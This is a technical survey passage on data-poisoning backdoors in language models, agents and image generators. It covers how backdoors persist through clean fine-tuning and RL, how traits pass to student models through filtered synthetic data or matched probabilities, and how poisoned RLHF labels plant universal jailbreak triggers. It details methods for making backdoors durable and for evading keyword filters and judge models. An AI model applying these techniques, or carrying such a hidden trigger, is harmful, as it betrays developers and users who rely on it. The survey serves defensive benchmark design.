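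A year earlier, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) had found that backdoors weakened much less. The backdoors made customer-service and web-browsing agents send private information to an attacker. After clean SFT on thousands of examples, the ASR was still above 90% for the customer-service agents and was 100% for the web agents. In a separate test, three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised a customer-service agent's task success rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

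Boisvert and colleagues attribute the result under reinforcement learning to training tasks that never contained the trigger and a reward that depended only on finishing the task. The model never took the malicious action during training, so it was never penalised for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would have earned full reward. A reward that checked for unauthorised actions might work better, but only on tasks that set off the backdoor.

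The two studies' disagreement about SFT is harder to explain. For the customer-service agents, the clean data may have been too remote from the backdoor, since only 70 of up to 5,000 examples came from customer service and the rest were general examples of calling tools. That can't explain the web agents' result, because their clean data was the original training set with the poison removed. The more likely reason is the strength of the attack. Boisvert and colleagues started this test from models trained with 25% or 50% poison, which meant more than 10,000 poisoned examples for the web agents. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 poisoned examples, each paired with a clean version of the same session.

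The studies also count successes differently. Zhan and colleagues let the agent take one action after the trigger and check whether that action is the malicious one. Boisvert and colleagues let the agent work through the whole task and count the attack as successful if the malicious action occurs at any point. If the trigger stayed in view for 20 steps and the agent had a 10% chance of taking the malicious action at each step, the first method would give an ASR of 10% and the second 88%.

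### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues trace survival through SFT to two properties of the released model.

Whether a backdoor survives later training depends partly on its initial strength, meaning how probable the model makes the target behaviour when the trigger is present. Attack success rate (ASR) is a poor guide to this. Suppose one model gives the malicious command a probability of 60% and another gives it 99.99%. If the tester always takes the most probable output, both have an ASR of 100%. But a small change in the weights could push the first probability below 50%, while the second would have to drop much further.

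The other is gradient compatibility. A gradient lists how the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The backdoor has a loss of its own, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the target behaviour. The developer never computes this loss, but every step of clean training changes it anyway. For one small step:

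backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when g_b · g_c is positive, because the weight change that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, and weakens it when the product is negative.

To test the two factors, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same SFT. When compatibility was roughly constant, the variants with the weakest backdoors finished with an ASR of 23%, and those with the strongest finished with up to 95%. When strength was roughly constant, ASR generally rose with compatibility, with some exceptions. The models in the table above fit this pattern. All three had negative compatibility, and the 7-billion-parameter model, which retained the most of its backdoor,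 had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility.

The evidence for strength is convincing. Compatibility is a less certain explanation because the formula covers only one training step, and the gradients change over the thousands of steps that follow. The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which Zhan and colleagues leave unexplained.

Attackers who control a model before its release can make its backdoor more persistent, so the survival rate of ordinary backdoors is not an upper limit.

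### A persistence ratio and its limits

A natural way to compare these results is to divide the ASR after a stage of training by the ASR before it:

persistence = ASR after the stage ÷ ASR before the stage

The 7-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues has a persistence of 0.20 over SFT and 1.00 over reinforcement learning. The ratios for successive stages multiply, so persistence over both is also 0.20.

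*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind, always measured from the moment of planting. Cui, Han and colleagues planted backdoors in three small models while training them to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In the main attacks, the trigger made the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, followed by programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in. The table shows three of their results.

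| Attack and model | ASR when planted | After clean reviews | After other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned trigger, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Tuned trigger, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct weight editing, Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |

The second row shows why the ratio should cover one stage at a time. Persistence from planting to the end is 0.17, but the ratios for the two stages are 0.04 and 4.25. The backdoor nearly vanished in the first stage, then partly returned in the second while the model was learning something else. A developer who tested the model only after the clean-review stage would have thought the backdoor was almost gone.

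In the third row the ratio exceeds 1, but Cui and colleagues report it as 100%, which hides any growth. The backdoor may also never have formed. Cui and colleagues followed the original set-up for the weight-editing attack and report no ASR for an unpoisoned model. If the target in that set-up is one of the two sentiment labels, an unpoisoned model would output it about half the time, so a backdoor that never formed would appear to persist perfectly. Subtracting the unpoisoned model's ASR from both numbers before dividing would correct for this.

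The ratio fails most badly on backdoors from pretraining. These are the ratios for SFT in the experiment of Hu and colleagues:

| Trigger | Model size | Before SFT | After SFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 19 |
| Company path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 3 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 33 |

By this measure the rare-string backdoor is the most persistent of the three, although it is by far the weakest. The ratio of 3 for the company path averages very different cases. The three 4-billion-parameter models had rates of about 1%, 4% and 85% before SFT, and between 83.8% and 97.7% after it. One has a ratio of at least 64 and another a ratio of at most 1.15, although their final rates were similar. The rate before SFT mostly reflects how well each model happened to handle an unfamiliar format.

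Ratios between later training stages are also misleading when the earlier rate is small. In the run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the Pass@32 rate rose from 0.3% after DPO to 1.4% after reinforcement learning. This is a nearly fivefold increase, but it amounts to only about 11 more prompts per 1,000.

One remedy is to choose a target behaviour that testers can measure throughout training, as Souly and colleagues did with gibberish and language switching. For agent behaviours, the ratio should start at the first checkpoint that can perform the ordinary task, and a benchmark should report rates from earlier checkpoints separately rather than use them as the denominator.

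Even a sound ratio covers only two points in training. Souly and colleagues planted the same language-switching backdoor using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, then continued pretraining on clean data. All three began with an attack success rate near 100%. One backdoor's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps, so a benchmark's ranking of them would depend on when it stopped.

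Clean training can also change which inputs set off a backdoor. In another of their experiments, the poisoned model sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining lowered the ASR slowly but quickly stopped these false activations. This made the backdoor weaker but also harder to find for a tester who didn't know the exact trigger.

A benchmark therefore needs checkpoints at these points:

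- immediately after the poisoned stage;
- at the first point where the model can do the ordinary task, if that comes later;
- after each clean stage;
- at several fixed points within each long stage.

At each checkpoint, a benchmark should record the attack success rate (ASR), the false trigger rate and the response to near-triggers, for both the poisoned model and a clean control at the same point in training. It should also record the probability of the target behaviour, because two backdoors with an ASR of 100% may differ greatly in strength. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. Such a collection lets other researchers add measurements without repeating the pretraining.

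### The clean training recipe

A persistence figure also depends on what the developer does to the model, and seemingly minor choices can change it several times over.

More training alone is not enough to remove a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same clean data, its ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. They then continued training in two ways from a point near the end of that run. Another 800 updates on the same data left the ASR at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new work sessions cut it to 2%. Novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop, because the agent had failed to fix the bug in the new sessions and the two continuations differed in length. Still, a benchmark that specified only the number of updates would not distinguish 3,100 updates on the same data from 3,100 on new sessions.

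Backdoor survival may also depend on overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's. In the main experiment, the two sets shared no programming tasks, and ASR after SFT was 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% for the 3-billion-parameter one. In an earlier version with some overlap, the rates were 40% and 49%. Overlap may not be the whole cause, because very few complete sessions appeared in both sets and the two versions differed in other ways. Still, the sixfold difference in the smaller model is large enough that benchmark creators should publish their exact data splits.

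Developers often mix old data into later training so that a model doesn't forget what it has learned, but this can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues tested the practice on a backdoor that they had designed to last. When they fine-tuned the model only on programming and mathematics, its accuracy on film reviews fell to 81% and the ASR to 67%. When they mixed in clean film reviews, accuracy was 88% and the ASR stayed at 100%. The backdoor had been planted in the film-review task, and helping the model keep its skill at that task seems to have kept the backdoor too.

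This looks inconsistent with the effect of the same reviews on the less durable backdoors, most of which faded during the first round of clean fine-tuning. But it fits the idea of compatibility, that data from the poisoned task can help or harm a backdoor depending on whether the two move the weights in the same direction. Benchmark designers can't assume that clean data from the same task is always the harder test, so they should include both related and unrelated data.

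Backdoors may not survive training on a large amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data and then on harmless instructions. After about 100,000 harmless examples, the ASR was near zero regardless of how much poisoned data they had used. Most of the studies above used far fewer clean examples, so some of the backdoors they describe as persistent might not have lasted with more.

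The amount of clean pretraining may also matter. In one extra run, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents. Its final Pass@32 rate for the rare string was 20.8%. Their three main runs at that model size used 100 billion tokens and about ten times as many poisoned documents, and none finished above 9.4%. A single run is weak evidence when results vary so much between seeds, but it is a reason to fix the size of the clean corpus as well as the amount of poison.

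At a minimum, then, a benchmark should publish the following for every clean stage:

| What to fix | Details |
|---|---|
| Data | Exact examples, their order, and the number of passes |
| Relation to the poison | Shared tasks, old data mixed back in, and examples that teach the opposite of the target behaviour |
| Training | Method, number of updates, batch size and learning rate |
| Reward, for reinforcement learning | What earns it, and whether any task contains the trigger |
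| Effect on ordinary skills | The clean control's scores before and after the stage |

The last row helps identify stages that change the model too little to test whether a backdoor persists. Such a stage will leave almost any backdoor in place, as the short round of DPO did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If a stage doesn't measurably improve the clean control, a persistence of 1.00 there is weak evidence that the backdoor is durable.

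The benchmark should use more than one training recipe. Developers use both short and very long recipes, and testing only a short one would make backdoors look permanent, while testing only a very long one would make them look harmless. The benchmark could run each backdoor through a brief adaptation to a new task, a long one on fresh data from the original task, and the full sequence of SFT, preference learning and reinforcement learning. It should also keep at least one recipe private, because Zhan and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both assume an attacker who cannot see the developer's data, which a public recipe would reveal. Distillation needs its own test because the student does not inherit the teacher's weights.

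## Can a compromised generator pass a backdoor on through synthetic data?

A student model can pick up a teacher's backdoor only from the teacher's outputs. Suppose a company downloads an open model that contains a backdoor, uses it to answer 50,000 questions, throws away the answers that look harmful or broken, and fine-tunes a smaller model on the rest. The company trains only on answers to its own questions and never handles the attacker's data.

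Poison could still reach the smaller model by three routes:

- visible poison: some of the answers openly contain what the attacker wants, such as praise for a product;
- hidden traces: every answer looks clean, but the wording differs slightly from what a clean model would write, and the student learns from the difference;
- matched probabilities: the company trains the student to reproduce the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token, which reveals more about the teacher than its text does.

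### Visible poison in text

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how much visible poison ordinary attacks put into synthetic data. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with 2% of the examples poisoned, then had the poisoned models answer other questions from the same public datasets. On the poisoned models themselves, the backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) above 85% in 12 of 15 tests.

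Very little of the poison reached the generated data. Liang and colleagues report that the infection rate, the share of generated items that visibly carry the poison, was below 0.1%. In their detailed results, it was below 0.1% in only nine of the 15 backdoor tests and reached 0.45% in one of the others. The rate was 1.10% for a triggerless attack that taught the model a false value for a mathematical constant. The backdoor tests had no clean model for comparison, so ordinary refusals or negative comments could account for some of the higher figures. Every rate was still below the 2% share of poison in the generator's training data.

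The reason is that the developer's questions are rarely about the poisoned subject. A model poisoned to praise Donald Trump will rarely praise him when asked to sort a list. Liang and colleagues checked about 4.3 million questions from three public datasets, and between 0.00% and 0.24% of them were about the poisoned subjects. They argue that poisoning even 40% of the generator's training data would not change this, because the attacker does not choose the questions.

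This finding covers general-purpose questions, and a specialised developer could get a different result. A company that wanted political commentary, for example, would ask about Trump far more often. The attack that Sun and colleagues studied in *PoisonForge* could be worse still, because it makes a model mention a chosen entity whenever it writes a poem. A developer who used such a model to generate 10,000 poems would trigger the behaviour with every prompt.

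Attackers can also design poison to spread. In the same study, a modified attack made models insert the poison into answers to unrelated questions, and the infection rate exceeded 50% in 13 of the 15 backdoor tests. The modification often weakened the original backdoor. It also made the poison much easier to notice, since a developer who read twenty answers would probably find it in about ten.

### Visible poison in images

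A developer who generates pictures to train a classifier needs examples of every class, including the one the attacker has poisoned. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, studied an attack that exploits this. When the developer prompts the compromised generator with ordinary class names, it adds a faint pattern to its pictures of one class, such as airplanes. The pictures do show airplanes, so their labels are correct. A classifier trained on them learns to associate the pattern with airplanes, and then labels a truck as an airplane if the picture contains the pattern.

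Lu and colleagues trained diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing random noise, on CIFAR-10 data with the pattern on all or half of the target class. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The table compares this classifier's ASR with that of a classifier trained directly on poisoned real pictures. Both were trained at the same poison rate, which is 5% of the training pictures when the whole target class is poisoned and 2.5% when half of it is.

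| Pattern | Whole class, direct | Whole class, through generator | Half of class, direct | Half of class, through generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

The simpler patterns, SIG and LC, lost no ASR when the generator learned them from training data in which the whole class carried them. The patterns with finer detail lost a quarter to a third of their ASR. When only half of the class carried the pattern, the generator reproduced it less consistently and every attack lost more ASR.

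A developer would have little reason to suspect the generator, because the classifiers trained with its pictures scored 94.2% to 94.6% on clean pictures, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained on real data alone. The gain was larger in a test with only five real pictures per class, where adding 800 generated ones raised clean accuracy by over ten points and the attack still worked.

Training an image generator from scratch is expensive, so an attacker would probably fine-tune an existing one. Ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion v1.5 gave an ASR of 2.5%. A modified procedure raised it to 46.5% for a variant of COMBAT and gave 63.7% for SIG. These figures may overstate the attack's success, because the test images contained stronger patterns than the generator had learned, two and a half times as strong for COMBAT. The results also omit the ASR of a clean control.

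A generator can also contain a backdoor that its normal output does not reveal. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that guides an image generator with an image such as an outline drawing. When the guiding image contained a small logo, the generator produced a particular pornographic picture. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 64% to 98%, depending on the dataset and generator. Poisoning more images did not always raise the ASR. For one combination of dataset and generator, it was 98% with 1% of the images poisoned, 74% with 5% and 92% with 10%.

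Lapid and Dubin tested the generator but did not train a second model on its pictures. A developer whose guiding images never contained the logo will probably collect clean pictures, much as a developer who asks a backdoored language model general-purpose questions collects clean text. A poisoned generator therefore does not always produce poisoned data, and an ASR measured on the generator is a weak predictor of what a student will learn.

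### Hidden traces

Filtering out visible poison may not be enough, because in subliminal learning a model passes on traits through data that shows no visible sign of them. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to favour a certain animal or tree, had it generate only numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student then named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Code also transmitted the preference. A misaligned teacher passed on its harmful behaviour even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

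The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested a possible reason. A teacher's preference for cats might change the numbers it writes through accidental connections in its own weights, which only a copy of the model would share. The preference might instead work through meaning, with the teacher writing the number nine more often because cats are said to have nine lives. Most models know that saying, so a link of this kind could also work between unrelated models.

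To tell these explanations apart, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the accidental explanation. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, and the noise might also have made the students easier to change by any kind of training. Earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect also support the accidental explanation.

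Subliminal learning is also unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it appears in only some open-weight models and settings, and that its strength can vary greatly with small changes to the prompt. Fine-tuning without the usual chat format removed it entirely. A single failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a generator is safe.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a related effect that occurs in ordinary text and does not need matching models. They had two teacher models, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, answer general questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They told each teacher to favour a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to keep its answers short. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 keyword patterns for the target, or in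 which GPT-5.1-mini detected any positive feeling towards it on any of three readings. The remaining answers look like plain short replies, such as a temperature conversion.

Students trained on these answers still came to favour the target. The ASR here is the share of 50 questions, all variants of "name your favourite", that the student answers with the target. On students from three other model lines, using data from Gemma-3, the rates varied widely:

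| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction scored 0%. For Reagan, Gemma-4, the student most closely related to the teacher, showed the weakest effect, so accidental connections in shared weights are unlikely to be the cause.

Draganov and colleagues next gave the developer extra defences. In one, a judge model received a full description of the attack and its target and removed whatever it flagged as suspicious. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini and, for comparison, the results of removing 10% of the answers at random.

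| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

They call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge but not for rewriting, which cut the average from 60% to about 33%. On the full GPT-4.1, the average fell less, from 57% to 39%. A substantial part of the effect therefore remains after rewriting.

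The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The rate is low partly because the attackers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove everything it flagged as suspicious. A defender's judge from another developer might catch more, but probably not everything. Even a classifier trained on samples of the poison was only about 30% accurate at telling the four targets and clean data apart, when guessing would give 20%. Filtering with it reduced the ASR for Stalin to 0% but left the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

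A developer who mixed in plenty of data from other sources would weaken the attack. In most of the tests, all of the training data came from the compromised teacher. When the researchers varied this, the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number: 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with a rare trigger.

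The result also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. The student named the target more than half the time with 5,000 answers to very open-ended questions, but less than 20% of the time with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended ones. A teacher can word a story in many ways but has almost no choice in how to word the answer to a sum.

Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which students favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect, and swapping the roles of Catholicism and Reagan worked much less well. In the Reagan-triggered version, the attacker had rewritten the questions as well as the answers, so that the questions carried faint traces of a liking for Reagan. A developer who wrote their own questions would not be exposed to this form of the attack.

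### Covert bias and the kind of text

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied social stereotypes, also found that the amount of freedom in the text mattered. The teacher models had weakened safety training and were instructed to treat a stereotype as fact. They wrote fiction, code and solutions to mathematics problems, and filters removed any mention of the stereotyped group.

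Cho and colleagues measured the effect with questions that the given information cannot answer, such as which of two people committed a crime. The correct reply is always "unknown". The score is the model's tendency to choose the stereotyped answer, multiplied by its error rate and by 100. A model that answers wrongly 40% of the time, with a stereotype tendency of 0.5, scores 20.

| Student | Rise after fiction | Rise after code |
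|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

Training on mathematics had no meaningful effect. Each figure in the table averages the highest scores reached during training, which somewhat exaggerates the rises. But the extra training alone does not explain the rises, because fiction from an ordinary teacher, whose safety training had not been weakened, slightly reduced Llama's bias.

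The effect was stronger when the teacher and student models came from the same family. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points after training on data from a Mistral teacher and by 6.6 after training on data from a Llama teacher. OLMo's score rose by 13.5 points with data from an OLMo teacher and fell by 2.7 with data from a Llama teacher. Reversed stereotypes, such as the idea that poor people are diligent, transferred only weakly. Cho and colleagues suggest that training mostly amplifies associations a model already has.

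That idea may also explain how Phantom Transfer crosses model families. Models trained on similar web text will have learned similar associations between a subject and certain ways of writing, and those associations could survive a paraphrase. Lists of numbers carry far fewer such associations, so transfer through them would depend on chance features of one model's weights. One result from Draganov and colleagues does not fit this explanation well. When they induced the preference by adding a vector to the teacher's internal activations, many of the answers praised the target openly, yet students usually named it less than 20% of the time.

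In both studies, the students' preferences and biases appear without a trigger, so neither main result is a backdoor. Cho and colleagues also tested whether the stereotype made the generated text more probable. This statistical test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but the tester had to know which stereotype to look for.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A developer with access to the teacher's weights can train a student on probabilities instead of text. At each position, let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the student gives to it. Training on text lowers −log q(v) for the single token that the teacher happened to produce. Matching lowers a sum over all the tokens, called the KL divergence:

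D = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

A backdoored teacher might refuse to answer when a trigger is present, and one word from the trigger might, on its own, raise the probability of a refusal from 0.01% to 1%. If 3,000 of the developer's questions contain that word, the teacher will refuse about 30 of them. A filter can delete those refusals, and the other 2,970 or so answers look normal. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns from all 3,000 questions that the word makes a refusal more likely.

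In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly. Their teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, refused 98.5% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger. For each teacher, they trained one student of the same size and a smaller one from the same family. The training data was either 3,000 lists of numbers or answers to 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. They tested four triggers: a nonsense word, two five-digit numbers, and a combination of three words that are common in Dolly. The table shows how often students refused triggered requests, averaged over the four students.

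| How the student trained | Common-word trigger | All four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Text: number lists | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Text: answers to questions | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Probabilities: number lists | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities: answers to questions | 57.5% | 31.0% |

Training students on sampled text did not measurably pass on the backdoor, but training them to match the teacher's probabilities on the Dolly questions did, at rates of up to 85.5%. Smaller students inherited less. With the common-word trigger, which was the most successful, the rates were 69.0% for the larger Qwen student and 19.0% for the smaller one, compared with 85.5% for the Gemma student the same size as its teacher and 56.5% for the smaller one. These four rates average 57.5%, but 31.0% is a fairer summary of the method. Most of these results come from a single training run.

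When students matched probabilities on number lists, the two numerical triggers produced refusals 13.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.3% for the two verbal triggers. A backdoor seems to transfer better when its trigger resembles the data the student trains on.

Grading by exact text match could have hidden the backdoor's transfer from teachers to students. The teachers used one fixed sentence to refuse, and the students paraphrased it. Searching for the exact sentence therefore gave an ASR of 0.0% for every student, including one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests according to a judge model. The search and the judge had agreed to within one point on the teachers, so testing the search only on them would not have revealed the problem.

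### Why ordinary backdoors often fail to transfer

Training a student model to match a backdoored teacher's probabilities does not always transfer the backdoor. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with well-known backdoors, five of them from *BackdoorLLM*, and trained a clean Llama 2 to match each model's probabilities on Alpaca. Each backdoor made its teacher comply with harmful requests. The students complied with at most 5.7% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and for half of the backdoors the trigger did not increase compliance.

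De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the trigger words appearing in only about 1% of the Alpaca instructions, so the teacher's probabilities seldom reflected the backdoor. Transfer was much stronger when the triggers consisted of common words, and it grew as more of the student's training questions contained at least one of those words. The table gives three of these results, with the false trigger rate (FTR) for comparison.

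| Teacher and student | Target behaviour | Student's ASR | Student's FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | Harmful compliance | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | Harmful compliance | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | Answering in French | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The last row is good evidence that a backdoor can pass from one developer's model to another's. In the middle row, the Mistral student complied just as often without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training but had not acquired a backdoor.

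Rarity cannot be the full explanation. The nonsense word tested by Mansurov and colleagues was also rare, yet students trained to match their teachers' probabilities on Dolly refused 21.5% of the requests containing it. Mansurov and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to training on text, but De Muri and colleagues also matched probabilities, so the two results conflict. One likely reason is that most of the Llama 2 teachers had weak backdoors. Five of the six complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, which left little to pass on. But the sixth complied with 93.3%, and its student with only 2.0%. The target behaviour may also matter, because a safety-trained student already refuses some requests but has to unlearn something before it will help with a harmful one.

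### What has to be sampled, shared or matched

Most of the differences between these results depend on how the teacher behaved while producing the data. Cloud's teacher favoured owls the whole time, and the teachers in Phantom Transfer favoured their targets in every answer, so any item could carry a little of the trait. A backdoored teacher behaves almost like a clean model when no trigger is present, so the text it produces then carries almost no trace of the backdoor. Text can carry a backdoor if the prompts contain the trigger, as they did with the name Michael in Clarke and colleagues' number lists.

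In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The teacher then generated 90,000 number sequences with no names and no French. A student trained to match the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position in these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. It also did so on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on. Planting the backdoor had evidently changed the teacher's probabilities slightly even on unrelated text.

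The backdoor also passed through sampled numbers, but that experiment used 4.5 million sequences, fifty times as many. One reason to expect such a gap is that sampled text is a noisier training signal than the teacher's probabilities. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the loss for training on text equals the KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the student, but each sample gives only a noisy estimate of that average, so the student needs many more. The fifty-fold difference is not an exact measure of the noise, because the two experiments also used different kinds of teacher and training.

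Dubiński and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in another experiment. They taught a teacher model an arbitrary numerical function, then had it continue lists of words. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on these lists predicted 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, while a student trained on the text of the same lists predicted 0%. The researchers had removed digits and task-related words from both the text and the probabilities. Text was enough to teach an easier skill, counting letters. Training on 11,000 ordinary answers raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. The student already had some of that ability, which again suggests that strengthening an existing ability is easier than teaching a new one.

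The conditions for each route are therefore quite different:

| Route | What the data must contain | How closely related the models must be |
|---|---|---|
| Visible poison | Prompts that touch the poisoned subject, task or class | No relationship needed |
| Hidden traces in text | A large share of items written while the trait was active, or very many items | Usually the same model for number lists; other families are possible for open-ended text |
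| Matched probabilities | Inputs that shift the teacher's probabilities, even if the text looks clean | A compatible vocabulary; most tests stay within one family |

### What a test must state

A result such as "the backdoor did not transfer" means little unless the study describes every step from the generator to the model trained on its data. The table lists the details a study should report and fills them in for the Phantom Transfer test with Reagan as the target.

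| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator, and how the attacker changed it | Gemma-3-12B, instructed to favour Reagan and write short answers |
| When the behaviour is active | In every answer |
| Prompts: source, number, and share that touch the trigger or subject | Alpaca, 52,000 before filtering; none that match the Reagan keywords |
| What the student trains on | Sampled text |
| Filter, and whether the attacker had used it first | GPT-5.1-mini with a description of the attack; the attacker had used the same model |
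| Share of the training data from the generator | 100% |
| Student, and its relation to the generator | GPT-4.1 Mini, from a different developer |
| Control | The same student, trained on answers from the same generator without the instruction to favour Reagan |
| Outcome before and after the filter | 78% (with a random 10% removed) and 68% |

A backdoor study should also report the generator's ASR, because a backdoor can fail to transfer simply because it is weak in the generator. If the student is trained to match the generator's probabilities, the study should report how many tokens are matched at each position and whether the filter applies to those tokens as well as to the text. The grader should accept paraphrases of the target behaviour, and the tester should validate the grader on students as well as on the generator.

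A reasonable minimum test would combine three sets of prompts (general, about the poisoned subject, and containing the trigger), both training methods, and three kinds of student (a copy of the generator's base model, a smaller model from the same family, and a model from another family). That makes 18 students for each backdoor, and another 18 trained the same way on data from a clean generator.

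## How can feedback be poisoned?

A dishonest judgement passes through several steps before it affects a model's answers. One round of RLHF has four:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator marks the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to give the marked answers higher scores.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

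DPO replaces the last two steps by training the language model to make the marked answer more probable relative to the other one.

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In RLHF, r is the reward model's score. In DPO, r measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice.

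Suppose a reward model scores a harmless answer 2 and a harmful one 1. The formula gives the harmless answer a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 for an honest label, which widens the gap between the scores, and 1.31 for a flipped label, which narrows it. The size of each effect depends on the slope of the loss, which has a magnitude of 0.27 for the honest label and 0.73 for the flipped one. At these scores, one flipped label therefore cancels nearly three honest ones.

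Flipping a few labels at random still does little lasting damage. If 5% of the labels on comparisons like this one are wrong, the reward model learns to give the harmless answer a 95% chance of being preferred, so it still ranks the answers correctly. But when only the attacker's prompts contain a trigger, every label on a triggered prompt is wrong, and there are no correct labels to offset them.

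### From the reward model to the final model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested this by simulating an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The aim was a universal backdoor, a word that would make the finished model comply with any harmful request. They poisoned part of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and trained Llama 2 models on the data. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

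| Poisoned comparisons | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

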